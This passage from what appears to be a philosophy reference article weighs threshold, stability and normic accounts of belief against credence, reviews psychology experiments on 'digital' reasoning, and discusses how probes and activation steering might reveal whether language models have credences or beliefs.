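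Buchak finds some support in the law. If a blue bus hits a car at night and the only evidence against the Blue Bus Company is that it runs 80% of the blue buses in the city, most courts would not hold the company liable. She thinks a court might do so if the evidence were instead a witness who is right 75% of the time. Legal rules serve purposes other than finding the truth, so this is weaker evidence than the phone case, and Buchak doesn't rely on it much. The phone case and the lottery count against the sufficiency part, and the preface counts against the necessity part. The phone case is the hardest of the three for a Lockean to answer, because giving up closure or consistency doesn't help.

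### Giving up closure and consistency

Kyburg, Foley and Christensen keep the Lockean thesis and give up closure. Two claims can each pass the threshold when their conjunction doesn't because, as Smith writes in *What Else Justification Could Be*, "Conjunction aggregates risk". A Lockean can still accept the weaker principle that if a single claim passes the threshold, so does anything it entails, since what it entails is at least as probable.

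The drawback is that someone may be right to accept every premise of an argument, accept that the argument is valid, and still withhold judgment on its conclusion. That seems reasonable for an argument with 100 uncertain premises but much less so for one with two. It also fits badly with the idea that belief simplifies reasoning, since someone who takes several things for granted relies on all of them at once. A dualist who thinks believing something means taking it for granted therefore has a reason to want closure that a credence-first philosopher may not share.

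Giving up closure doesn't make the lottery beliefs consistent. A person who never combines them still has 101 beliefs that she knows can't all be true. Easwaran and Fitelson argue that rational people can have inconsistent beliefs if their credences are coherent and they follow the Lockean thesis.

The scoring method that Easwaran and Dorst use to derive a threshold shows why someone might accept inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 19 points, which gives a threshold of 0.95. Someone who believes of each of the 100 tickets that it will lose is certain to have 99 true beliefs and one false one, so she scores 99 − 19 = 80. If she withheld judgment on every ticket, she would score 0. She knows that one of her beliefs is false but can't tell which, and giving up all 100 to avoid the mistake would lower her score.

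Critics object that people normally treat an inconsistency as a reason to change their minds. A Lockean can explain much of this. At least one belief in any inconsistent set must be false, so the beliefs' probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. At a threshold of 0.95, each belief has at most a 0.05 chance of being false, so an inconsistent set must contain at least 20 beliefs. If someone finds that three of her beliefs conflict, at least one of them deserves a credence of 2/3 or less, which is below the threshold, so she should give it up. A Lockean also never has to believe a contradiction, because its probability is 0. But she can claim this only if she also rejects closure, which would require her to believe the conjunction of the 101 beliefs, and that conjunction is a contradiction.

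### Certainty, and belief on bare statistics

A Lockean can keep both closure and consistency by raising the threshold to 1, since conjunctions of claims with probability 1 also have probability 1. She then doesn't have to believe that a ticket will lose or that Jake took the phone, because her credence in each is less than 1. But the historian can no longer believe any of her 100 claims, and you can't believe the witness who saw Jake. To recover these beliefs, a defender has to say that people ignore small chances of error in some contexts, and then explain why you may ignore the chance that the witness is wrong but not the chance that Barbara is the thief.

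Alternatively, Lockeans can accept that a person may believe things based on statistics alone. *Justification as would-be knowledge* defends this approach for lotteries, arguing that a belief is justified when the evidence makes it likely enough, and that this plausibly explains why someone can be justified in believing that her ticket will lose. Many everyday beliefs, such as a doctor's belief that a healthy patient will recover from a routine operation, also seem to rest on frequencies, and they would be in doubt if statistics alone never justified belief. Buchak avoids this problem by claiming only that statistics sometimes fail to justify belief, but she then has to explain when they fail.

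"I think my ticket will lose" is an ordinary thing to say, and if belief is as weak as Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre claim, it may report a reasonable belief. The approach is harder to accept in Jake's case, because it means that his protest is mistaken and you should believe he is a thief. A Lockean could reply that you should believe it but not act on it or blame him until you know more. She also has to give up closure, because all 100 lottery beliefs are now rational.

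Jackson mentions a less popular reply, which denies that the statistic justifies a high credence. This would rescue the thesis from the phone case, but it would also remove the reason for betting on Jake. Over many such thefts, a person who refused to favour the man would lose money to one who favoured him.

### Errors that call for explanation

Smith thinks the mistake is to treat justification as a matter of likelihood. In his main example, a random number generator sets the background colour of his computer. One value in a million makes it red, and the rest make it blue. He turns on the computer and leaves the room without looking. Bruce, who knows nothing about the generator, walks in and sees a blue screen.

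Smith hasn't looked at the screen, but his evidence makes it 99.9999% likely that it is blue. Bruce has looked, but his evidence supports a somewhat lower probability, because he could be hallucinating or someone could be shining a coloured light on the screen. Yet Bruce can simply say that the screen is blue, while Smith should say that it almost certainly is but that he hasn't looked.

Smith explains the difference by asking what would follow if each of them were wrong. If Bruce saw a blue screen and it was red, something must have gone wrong with his eyes or the lighting. If the generator picked red, nothing need have gone wrong, because red was one of a million equally likely values. Smith says that Bruce's evidence *normically supports* the claim that the screen is blue, and defines this in terms of how normal different situations are. In outline:

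> Evidence E normally supports P if and only if the most normal situations in which E and P are both true are more normal than the most normal situations in which E is true and P is false.

In this sense, something can be normal without being frequent. Suppose Tim would get home by six every day if roadworks didn't keep delaying him. Smith thinks we can say that Tim is normally home by six, even if he is late most days, because each late arrival has an explanation and arriving on time would not need one.

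The account gives the results that Buchak wants. If the witness is wrong about Jake, there must be some explanation, such as poor light or a grudge. If Barbara took the phone in spite of the statistic, no such explanation is needed, because women commit 1 in 11 thefts. The account also gives the right result in Kelly's case. When she thought that a contestant who hated her would choose the winner, a win would have needed explaining, whereas a particular ticket winning a fair lottery does not.

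It also preserves closure. *Justification, knowledge and normality* (Littlejohn, 2020) describes the view as requiring that a claim be true in all the most normal situations that fit the evidence. If two claims are each true in all of those situations, so is their conjunction. No lottery ticket loses in all of them, because a win by any one ticket is as normal as a win by any other. The view therefore doesn't support believing that a particular ticket will lose, and the paradox doesn't arise.

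The preface is a problem for this account. If each of the historian's claims is true in the most normal situations that fit her evidence, then so is the conjunction of all 100. On this account, she is therefore justified in believing the conjunction, even though her credence in it is only 0.37. Jackson counts Smith among those who accept this. With 1,000 claims, her credence should be about 0.00004, and the account would still support the belief. Someone could answer that the historian knows from experience that even careful books contain errors, so a flawless book isn't normal. But Smith would then need to explain why this experience undermines her belief in the whole book and not her belief in any single claim.

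One can also question why normic support should matter so much. Bruce runs a greater risk of being wrong than Smith does, so someone who wants to have true beliefs and avoid false ones would seem to do better with Smith's evidence. Smith can reply that if Bruce is wrong, Bruce can blame something other than the way he formed his belief. That explains why we would excuse Bruce, but it is less clear that it makes his evidence better.

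Smith doesn't offer a complete theory of which events call for explanation, and some cases are hard to judge. A random mutation can cause cancer even when nothing unusual has happened to the patient. If such a mutation needs no special explanation, a young man with no symptoms may not be justified in believing that he doesn't have cancer. Most people would find that standard of justification too strict.

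### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep closure, consistency and a version of the Lockean thesis together. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, holds that rational belief requires a credence that is not only high but stays high as evidence comes in. In the formulation that Staffel discusses, a claim A is stable if

> P(A | B) > 1/2 for every claim B that is compatible with A and has a probability above 0

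where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. In a finite case where A has a probability below 1, there is a simple test. A is stable exactly when each possibility in which it is true is more probable than all the possibilities in which it is false put together. The worst evidence for A would rule out every way for it to be true except the least likely one and leave every way for it to be false. If that last way has probability a and the ways for A to be false have a total probability of b, the probability of A falls to a/(a + b), which is above 1/2 only if a is greater than b.

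Suppose a woman is wondering how her friend will get to dinner. Her credences are 0.6 that he will take the train, 0.25 that he will take the bus, 0.1 that he will take a taxi and 0.05 that he will cycle. The test gives these results:

- "Train" is stable, because 0.6 is greater than 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.4.
- "Train or bus" is stable, because 0.25 is greater than 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.
- "Train, bus or taxi" is stable, because 0.1 is greater than 0.05.
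- "Train or taxi" has a probability of 0.7 but isn't stable, because 0.1 is less than 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3. If she learned that he wasn't taking the train, its probability would fall to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

The claim that he will travel in one of the four ways is also stable, since its probability is 1. Leitgeb requires the strongest claim a person believes to be stable, and the person then believes everything that follows from it. If the strongest claim the woman believes is that her friend will take the train or the bus, her threshold is 0.85. She therefore also believes that he will take the train, the bus or a taxi, but she doesn't believe that he will take the train.

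Her beliefs all follow from one claim that could be true, so they are consistent and closed under conjunction. They also fit the Lockean thesis. Any claim that doesn't follow from "train or bus" must be false in at least one of those two cases, so its probability is at most 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is below 0.85. A threshold chosen without regard to stability might break closure. At 0.7, she would believe both "train or bus" and "train or taxi". Together these entail that he will take the train, which has a probability of only 0.6.

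The theory leaves open which stable claim should be the strongest one she believes. Leitgeb lets this depend on the stakes, her interests and what she is paying attention to. In his earlier work, as in a similar theory by Horacio Arló-Costa and Arthur Paul Pedersen, she always believes the strongest stable claim available, so she would have to believe that her friend will take the train.

### How the question is divided

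Suppose a woman wants to know which ticket will win a fair lottery with 100 tickets, and treats each ticket's winning as a separate possibility with a probability of 0.01. The claim that ticket 1 will lose is true in 99 of these possibilities and false in one. It isn't stable, because none of the 99 is more probable than the one in which it is false. If she learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, her credence that ticket 1 would lose would fall to 1/2. No other claim that rules out a ticket is stable either, so the strongest thing she can believe is that some ticket will win. She doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose, so the paradox doesn't arise.

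If she only wants to know whether ticket 1 will win, there are two possibilities, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. "Ticket 1 will lose" is now stable, because 0.99 is greater than 0.01, and she can believe it with a threshold of 0.99. She has stopped distinguishing between the other 99 tickets, but has learned nothing new about the lottery. Closure still holds for what she believes while considering either question, but it doesn't hold for beliefs combined across the two questions.

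Staffel suggests Leitgeb could reply that some ways of dividing up the possibilities are more natural than others, and that the most natural way in a lottery is to treat each ticket separately. But "Will my ticket win?" is surely a natural question for someone who has just bought a ticket.

The problem also arises outside lotteries. Suppose the friend's train has 60 seats and he is equally likely to sit in any of them. If the woman starts wondering where he will sit, the single possibility that he takes the train, with a probability of 0.6, becomes 60 possibilities with a probability of 0.01 each. "Train or bus" is no longer stable, because 0.01 is less than 0.15. No claim with a probability below 1 is stable any more, so thinking about seats forces her to give up her belief about how he will travel. A defender can reply that she had no reason to consider the seats, but people do wonder about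 such details without losing their other beliefs.

Hans Rott reaches a similar conclusion in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, which argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. Douven and Rott report that, in Rott's calculations, randomly chosen probabilities gave a person an informative set of beliefs much more often under a rival theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly than under Leitgeb's.

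The stability theory can also be too permissive. Staffel notes that people are reluctant to accept lottery beliefs even when the tickets have different chances of winning. Suppose a wheel of fortune has four sectors, with probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. These are the same probabilities as for the friend's journey, so if the theory permits the belief that he won't cycle, it also permits the belief that the wheel won't stop on the smallest sector. Anyone who thinks lottery beliefs are irrational will want to treat the two cases differently.

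In the phone case, Jake and Barbara are the only suspects, so there are two natural possibilities, with probabilities of 0.91 for Jake and 0.09 for Barbara. "Jake took it" is stable, so the theory permits you to believe it on the statistic alone. Buchak shows that a credence based on statistics need not be easier to overturn than one based on a witness. Suppose that a new witness, who is right 75% of the time, contradicts the evidence in each of her bus cases. The credence based on the market share falls from 0.8 to about 0.57, while the credence based on the first witness falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

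Staffel concludes that Leitgeb must either say that his theory isn't about belief in the ordinary sense or add rules against lottery beliefs and beliefs based on bare statistics. But if he adds the rules, they provide the explanation and stability adds very little to it. Buchak points out that a guilty look and a crime statistic might make Jake's guilt equally probable. She thinks only the look could justify believing that he's guilty, because his guilt would have caused the look. Probabilities alone don't generally distinguish causes from correlations, so she concludes, more broadly than Staffel, that no rule based only on a person's credences could capture this difference.

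### From rational belief to belief itself

These arguments concern what people ought to believe, and Buchak says she is not directly addressing what belief is. The contradiction in the lottery paradox does not count against the threshold view as an account of what belief is, since people can have inconsistent beliefs.

The verdicts about the phone are more of a threat to the view that belief is credence above a fixed level. Suppose that, given the statistic, you should have a credence of 0.91 that Jake is guilty but shouldn't believe it, and that, given the witness, you should have a credence of 0.9 and may believe it. If you can be rational in both cases, the view is false. If the level were 0.9 or lower, you couldn't have the right credence in the first case without believing that Jake is guilty. If it were higher, you couldn't believe it in the second case while having the right credence.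 The argument also works against a weak dualist who ties belief to a fixed level of credence.

A credence-first philosopher has to reject one of the verdicts. Her best option is probably to say that people who seem to withhold belief are withholding only an assertion or an accusation. Someone who won't say flatly that her ticket will lose may believe it will, but think that flat statements require near-certainty. Someone who won't accuse Jake may believe he took the phone, but think it unfair to accuse anyone on such evidence. This reply is more convincing for the lottery, where "I think it will lose" sounds fine, than for the phone, where "I think Jake took it" already sounds unfair.

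A belief-first philosopher can accept all of Buchak's verdicts. She can say that the statistic justifies believing that Jake *probably* took the phone, and that the witness also justifies believing that he took it. A strong dualist would say that someone who has only the statistic has a high credence that Jake took the phone but doesn't believe it. On both descriptions, people withhold the belief that he took it in the same circumstances, so the phone case gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

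## What psychology shows about graded and all-or-nothing attitudes

Experiments might decide between the views even though examples like the stolen phone don't, as long as the views disagree about which attitudes a person holds at the same time or how people use them.

### What each view predicts

The credence-first view and weak dualism both predict that belief and high credence always occur together, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't show which of them is right, but a clear exception would count against both. The belief-first view predicts that everyone with a credence has a matching belief about probability.

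Jackson suggests asking people what they believe and then how confident they are of the same claims. If they called everything they believe highly probable, this would be some evidence for the credence-first view. If they refused to give a level of confidence for some beliefs, this would be a problem for that view, although some credences may be hard to notice. Asking people how confident they are could also create the confidence it is meant to measure. Jackson would therefore ask them whether they had formed their confidence on the spot or already had it, but it is doubtful that they could tell.

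Another approach is to look at how people use their uncertainty. Someone who is 0.65 confident of a claim should give some weight to the 0.35 chance that it is false when she draws further conclusions, while someone who simply takes the claim to be true will give that possibility no weight.

### Treating the likelier option as true

Suppose a man sees a furry animal in the distance and is 0.7 confident that it is a rabbit and 0.3 confident that it is a skunk. He thinks that 80% of rabbits hop and 2% of skunks do. His credence that the animal will hop should be

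> 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.57

*Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) discusses an experiment that Murphy and Ross published in 1994. Participants saw drawings by several children, including five triangles, three of them by a child called Bob. Nearly everyone said that a new triangle was probably Bob's, with about 60% confidence. But when they predicted the new triangle's colour, they relied only on the colours in Bob's drawings, as though they were certain he had drawn it.

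Johnson and colleagues tested whether people do the same with causes. In one of their stories, a lake has lost both its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails cause both losses. Scuta snails cause only the loss of sculpin, and aspera snails only the loss of crayfish, so the lake might instead have both scuta and aspera snails. People tend to prefer an explanation with one cause, so most should favour the juga snails. Participants then estimated, from 0 to 100, the probability that bacteria had also proliferated in the lake.

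The stories came in three versions. In the baseline version, lakes "occasionally" have the bacteria whichever explanation is right. In the second, lakes with juga snails "usually" have them, and in the third, lakes with the other two species "usually" do. People who take both explanations seriously should give a higher estimate in the second and third versions than in the baseline, while people who treat the juga explanation as certain should give a higher estimate only in the second.

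Each experiment began with about 120 people recruited online. The main analyses cover those who consistently favoured the expected explanation, or at least rated it no lower than the other, though Johnson and colleagues say that the results were similar with everyone included who had passed the attention checks. The average estimates were:

| How participants learned which cause was likelier | People analysed | Baseline | Likelier cause "usually" brings bacteria | Less likely cause "usually" brings bacteria |
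|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was simpler, and they chose an explanation | 78 | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| It was simpler, and they rated the probability of each | 72 | 60 | 71 | 59 |
| The story gave chances of about 65% and 35% | 91 | 66 | 71 | 61 |
| As above, with "occasionally" and "usually" explained as about 20% and 80% | 72 | 34 | 65 | 48 |

In the first three experiments, the less likely cause did not affect people's reasoning in the way their uncertainty would predict. Those who rated the two explanations gave the simpler one a probability of 66% on average and the other 34%, but then reasoned as though the 34% were zero. Johnson and colleagues call this treating beliefs in a "digital" way.

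Johnson (2017), in *Cognition as Sense-Making*, adds two variations. In one, participants favoured an explanation because it didn't predict a symptom that nobody had checked for. In the other, they learned how common each cause was among lakes with the same symptoms. The less likely cause again had no reliable effect on their estimates. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, report eight studies in all and reach the same conclusion. Johnson and Hill, in *Belief digitization in economic prediction*, found a similar pattern when they asked people to predict asset prices.

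The strength of this evidence depends on how much the less likely cause should have affected estimates. In the second experiment, changing "occasionally" to "usually" for the likelier cause raised estimates by about 10 points. The same change for the other cause, which was about half as probable, should have raised them by about 5, but they fell by 1. That gap is small given how much individual answers varied. The first experiment provides stronger evidence, because the likelier cause raised estimates by 21 points. If those participants were also about two-thirds confident in that cause, the other one should have raised estimates by about 11, but they fell by 2.

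The third experiment is harder to interpret because people gave the bacteria an average probability of 66% even when both kinds of snail brought them only "occasionally". Some participants may just have repeated the 65% in the story.

In the fourth experiment, people did take the less likely cause into account. The correct answers for the three versions, using all the numbers, are 20, 59 and 41. Treating the likelier cause as certain gives 20, 80 and 20. Participants' average answers of 34, 65 and 48 fit the full calculation much better, although the less likely cause still had too little influence. So people know that the other possibility matters, and can use it when they have all the figures. Johnson mentions that the answers may also have improved because 20% and 80% are further apart than "occasionally" and "usually" sounded to participants.

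### Rounding or a change of context

Jackson thinks that results like these, with some philosophical argument, tentatively support dualism, because people report a graded attitude to the snails and then rely on an all-or-nothing one. But a credence-first philosopher can say that the participants had no attitude besides a credence of about 0.65, which they rounded up to make the next step easier, just as a shopper can treat $19.95 as $20 when adding up her bill without forming a second opinion about the price.

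This explanation also fits the fourth experiment, in which people had less need for a shortcut. It fits better than the idea that people ignore the alternatives once their credence passes some fixed level. Participants in the third and fourth experiments gave the likelier cause the same average probability, 65.4%, but only those in the third ignored the other cause. If 65.4% had been above the fixed level, both groups should have ignored the other cause. The credence-first philosopher therefore needs both credence and rounding to explain these results.

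A dualist who follows Ross and Schroeder could answer that by belief she means a habit of rounding. But Ross and Schroeder had small risks in mind, such as a ticket scanner failing, and the participants ignored a chance of about one in three. Few people who gave the juga snails a 65% chance would say they had settled the question. If the participants did believe that the lake had juga snails, belief is fairly weak, as Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre argue, and a less reliable guide than many dualists suggest.

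The experiments also didn't measure belief separately from credence. Participants chose an explanation or rated its probability, and then made a prediction. To test dualism more directly, researchers could take people who all give a probability of 65% that the lake has juga snails, ask which of them believe that it does, and see whether only the believers ignore the other species. If so, belief would affect predictions in a way that credence alone doesn't explain. If everyone ignored the other species equally, rounding would be the simpler explanation.

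Clarke's view that belief is a credence of 1 in a context suggests a different account. While people are predicting bacteria, they may stop taking the less likely snails seriously, so their credence in the juga snails is temporarily 1. When the story gives every figure, they keep both possibilities in mind. This account doesn't treat belief as a second attitude alongside credence, and it explains why someone can say 65% on one page and reason as if certain on the next.

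The difficulty is that the context hardly changed. In the second experiment, participants rated both explanations on one page and predicted the bacteria on the next, which repeated the information about both. For Clarke's account to hold, they must have stopped taking a one-in-three possibility seriously within moments, prompted only by the new question. Clarke can accept that contexts change this quickly, but evidence of the change other than the prediction itself would help. An experimenter could interrupt people just as they make the prediction and offer them a bet on which snails are in the lake. If their credence has risen to 1, they should accept terms they would have refused a page earlier. But the offer itself might make them reconsider the other snails, as Clarke would expect.

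The belief-first view explains the results at least as easily. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people can explicitly represent the thought "there is a 65% chance of X", but must convert it to a true-or-false format before using it in further inferences. A belief-first philosopher would call that thought a belief about probability. She could add that people did better in the fourth experiment because they could treat the task as arithmetic, which is also how Holton explains why natural frequencies help doctors. So the findings count against the view that people automatically reason with precise credences, but they don't show that belief and credence are two irreducible attitudes.

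### Weisberg's argument for two kinds of belief

Weisberg defends dualism on psychological grounds in *Belief In Psyontology* (2020). He holds that beliefs come in two kinds, categorical and graded, and that neither is more basic. He thinks people who talk about belief in on/off terms aren't speaking loosely about their credences. According to Jackson, he draws on research into judgment and decision-making, cognitive closure, and memory and metacognition, and makes the same general argument in each area. People sometimes treat a claim as flatly true and at other times as a matter of probability, and he thinks two kinds of attitude explain this best.

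Murphy and Ross's triangles show how the argument works for judgment. People say that Bob probably drew the new triangle, then predict its colour as though he certainly did. A person reaches cognitive closure when they settle a question and stop looking for evidence about it. Suppose two women are equally confident that a restaurant is open on Mondays, but one has settled the matter and the other is still checking reviews. If this is possible, their confidence doesn't explain the difference between them. A credence-first philosopher could say that the second woman has more time, or minds a wasted journey more. To rule that out, a study would have to match people for what they stand to lose as well as for confidence.

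Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, including judging how far to trust a memory. Suppose a man tries to remember a friend's birthday, and the 12th of May comes to mind. He also has some sense of how likely this date is to be right, which helps him decide whether to send a card or look it up. A dualist can say that the man believes the birthday is the 12th of May and that his sense of how likely this is is a credence. But the 12th of May might simply be the date in which he has the highest credence. A belief-first philosopher would say that he has a second belief, about how reliable his memory is.

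The dualist's reading would gain some support if people reliably retrieved an answer before working out how confident they were in it. But this would also be compatible with the belief-first view, since a person could form a belief about the answer and then a belief about its probability. Clarke also complains that some of the studies Weisberg relies on measured reported confidence or explicit judgments of probability. Those reports could express beliefs about probability just as well as credences.

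Jackson quotes Weisberg's claim that belief and credence "cooperate in effective and efficient reasoning". The snail experiments only partly fit this claim. Ignoring the less likely cause saves effort, but the participants made predictions that conflicted with the probabilities they had just given. Staffel worried that relying on a belief takes too much calculation if one adjusts one's other credences properly. These participants seem to have avoided the calculation by not making the adjustment.

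### When people call a belief probabilistic

Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, asked when people describe *someone else's* belief as all-or-nothing and when they describe it as a probability. They propose that people distinguish beliefs whose main purpose is to be accurate from beliefs that serve other purposes, such as loyalty or religious commitment.

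In the first of their three studies, 383 American adults each read one story, and half the stories were about accuracy. In one pair of stories, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a humanitarian organisation. In the accuracy version, Adam doubts the rumour because it doesn't fit what he knows about John, and he would accept strong evidence of guilt. In the other version, he wants to be a loyal friend and would resist such evidence. Both versions end with Adam believing that John didn't steal the money. Participants then said whether it was natural to describe Adam as believing there was some percentage chance that John was innocent, or whether he "simply believes" that John was innocent.

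People who read about a motive such as loyalty were more likely to choose "simply believes", with odds about 1.7 times as high. They were also more likely to fill a gap in the story with "believes" instead of "thinks". The characters didn't seem reliably more certain in one version than in the other, and both differences in word choice remained after Vesga and colleagues controlled for perceived certainty. This complicates Dorst's use of "think" to test claims about belief, because "think" and "believe" seem to suggest slightly different attitudes.

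The second study, with 723 people, reversed the inference. Alex tells a survey company that there is alien life on Earth, while Blaine says that there is a 98% chance of it. Participants thought Blaine was more likely than Alex to have followed the evidence and to change their mind if given new evidence. In the third study, 740 people judged which of the two had taken a particular action. The action was either anonymously donating $1,000 to research on threats from aliens, which makes sense only if there are aliens, or becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts, which signals commitment whether or not there are any. On average, people favoured Alex for both actions, probably because Alex seemed more certain, but less strongly for the donation.

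These findings are about people's theory of other minds. Vesga and colleagues say that this theory could in principle differ from how minds work, though they think that a systematic distinction in how people explain behaviour is indirect evidence of a real one. That is reasonable, since people need some understanding of how others think to predict what they will do. But people can also draw a stable distinction where there is only one thing, as observers once did between the morning star and the evening star, which are both Venus. Mandelbaum and Ballarini likewise warn against confusing the word or the concept "belief" with the mental state.

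Even if people's theory is right, it isn't clearly dualism. Jackson takes an early version of this research to suggest that people find it natural to attribute both a binary and a probabilistic attitude toward the same claim. But in the published version of the first study, each participant read about only one character, with one kind of motive. The results show that motives affect which description people prefer, not that people think Adam has both attitudes at once. The probabilistic option was also worded as *believing* that there is an x% chance, which is how a belief-first philosopher would describe a credence. Most participants chose the binary description overall, so people don't reserve it for beliefs that serve loyalty or faith.

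Asking people about their own beliefs avoids some of this. According to *Intellectual humility and probabilistic belief*, people naturally say that bribery is immoral without giving a probability, whereas they can easily give a Democrat an 80% chance of winning an election. If someone firmly believed that bribery is immoral but could make no sense of giving it a probability, the credence-first view would have to explain her belief. But she might have a high credence and just dislike putting odds on moral questions.

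### Graded signals in perception and memory

Psychologists also find graded states that people never report. Suppose a walker judges the height of a ledge by looking at it and by feeling for it with her foot. Her eyes suggest 60 cm and her foot 66 cm, and sight is twice as reliable here. A common kind of model predicts that her brain will combine the two by giving sight twice the weight:

> (2 × 60 + 1 × 66) / 3 = 62 cm

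To do this, her brain has to keep track of how reliable each source is. But as far as she can tell, the ledge just looks and feels about 62 cm high. She may know nothing about the weights and be unable to use them for anything else, so they may not amount to credences about the ledge or support the credence-first view. Jackson lists Alex Byrne, who has written on perception and probability, among the philosophers who doubt that humans have credences. Anyone who shares this doubt can say that the weights belong to the mechanism that produces her belief, much as Moon and Jackson say about honeybees that keep track of nectar.

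A mental signal can come in degrees without being a credence. A face, for example, can seem more or less familiar. If a woman has no idea who a man is, a strong feeling that his face is familiar may make her confident that she has met him. If she knows that he is an actor, the same feeling may make her confident only that she has seen him on television. The feeling is equally strong in both cases but supports confidence in different claims, so it can't be identical to her confidence in either. It is evidence that she interprets using her other beliefs.

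This suggests a rough test, that a credence should be about a particular claim, respond to the person's other opinions, and be available for more than one task. The weights in the ledge example probably fail it. The 65% that participants gave the juga snails does better, because they could report it and, when they had the other numbers, use it to predict something else. A belief-first philosopher can still call it a belief about probability, but she can't dismiss it as mere processing.

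Dualists have to apply the same test to the all-or-nothing side. Johnson and colleagues now explain digitization by a limit on people's ability to simulate several hypothetical worlds. If that is right, a participant may drop the less likely snails because she can imagine only one lake at a time, without believing that the lake has juga snails. To show that she believes it, an experiment would have to find the same commitment elsewhere, for example in what she says about the lake when nobody asks for a number, or in whether she would test the water before treating it.

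## What each view would require of a machine

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's list separately. The numbers computed in the layers are the model's activations. The model uses the last token's list in the final layer to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a longer passage, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the input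 and repeats the process.

Models learn to do this through training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning then changes how the model responds, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

An output probability is the probability that a particular token comes next, so it isn't a credence, which is a degree of confidence that a claim is true. After "Once upon a", the token "time" has a probability close to 1, but there is no claim for the model to be confident of. In a sentence about where New Orleans is, "Louisiana" could lose probability to "the", as in "the southern United States", without the model being any less confident of the city's location.

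To find something closer to a credence, researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that receives the activations but not the sentence that produced them. They usually train it on sentences they already know to be true or false. Suppose a sentence produced only two activations, 1.5 and 0.8, instead of thousands. A simple probe might multiply the first by 2 and the second by −1 and add the results to get 2.2. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−2.2), turns this into a reading of about 0.9. The reading could mean that the model is fairly sure of the claim, or only that the probe is unsure what the model represents. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) therefore treats its probe's readings as estimates, not as direct observations of a model's credences.

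### Confidence and a threshold

On the credence-first view, a model has beliefs if it has a graded state that functions as confidence and is sometimes strong enough to count as belief. The state should respond to evidence and influence what the model does in more than one kind of task, so a number that merely goes up when a sentence is true isn't enough. Suppose a model is helping someone plan a trip, and a probe reads 0.7 for "The museum is open on Mondays". If a researcher changes the activations so that the reading rises to 0.95, the model should be more likely to recommend a Monday visit, to answer "yes" when asked if the museum is open on Mondays, and to accept a bet that it is.

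Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They measured models' confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again and let the models decline to answer. In one model, they also changed the activations directly. It declined less often when they pushed the activations towards the pattern typical of high confidence, and more often when they pushed them towards the pattern typical of low confidence. Without this step, the correlation between confidence and declining could have been due to something else that affected both.

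They estimated that GPT-4o, one of the models, was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was about 77%. The instructions had warned it that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, so 77% is its threshold for answering under those instructions. It may not be the threshold for belief, because a model, like a person, might believe things it wouldn't risk asserting.

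On many credence-first views, believing is like being tall, so the model needs only the graded state, and nothing special has to happen inside it at any particular level. Philosophers who tie the threshold to the stakes would expect it to move when the instructions change the stakes. Those who think belief is credence 1 would also need evidence that the model ignores some possibilities entirely while it works on a task.

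The clearest evidence against the credence-first view of a model would be a graded state that affects only some of what confidence should affect. If raising the museum reading changed the model's answer to a direct question but not its recommendation or its bets, the probe would have found something specific to answering questions, not a credence. A state that responded to the wrong things would also count against the view. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that language models respond with low confidence when given irrelevant evidence, which should leave a credence unchanged. Irrelevant information sways people too, so a few lapses don't rule out credences. But a state that changed as much in response to irrelevant evidence as to relevant evidence would hardly count as confidence.

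### Probability as part of what the model believes

On Moon and Jackson's view, a model that is fairly confident of rain must believe something like "rain is likely". A researcher would therefore need to find an all-or-nothing state that the model can have towards ordinary claims, and then the same state towards claims about probability. These beliefs would also have to explain how the model deals with uncertainty. For example, if a researcher replaced the belief that rain is likely with the belief that it is unlikely, the model should stop recommending an umbrella.

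The model would at least need to understand probability, which can be tested. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) has models express numerical probabilities in words and then convert the words back into numbers. A model passes if it describes 20% as "unlikely" and later converts "unlikely" to about 20%. It fails if it converts the word to 45%, though some drift is to be expected because "unlikely" covers a range. But passing doesn't show that the model's own uncertainty consists of beliefs about probability, because a credence-first philosopher would also expect a capable model to know what "unlikely" means.

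*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) instead identifies directions in a model's activations that correspond to categories such as possible events, and finds that a sentence's position along these directions helps predict how people classify the event it describes. The belief-first view would require representations of this kind, since "it might be that" is one of the expressions Moon and Jackson use to define credence. But a model can represent an event as possible without believing that it is, and the paper compares the representations with human judgments, not with the model's own choices under uncertainty.

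The view would lose support if a graded state guided the model's choices and its representations of probability played no part. Suppose raising the museum reading made the model recommend a Monday visit, while changing its state regarding "The museum is probably open on Mondays" made no difference. A defender could reply, as Moon and Jackson do about honeybees, that the graded state is a mechanism and not a credence. This reply is less convincing if the same state affects recommendations, answers and bets.

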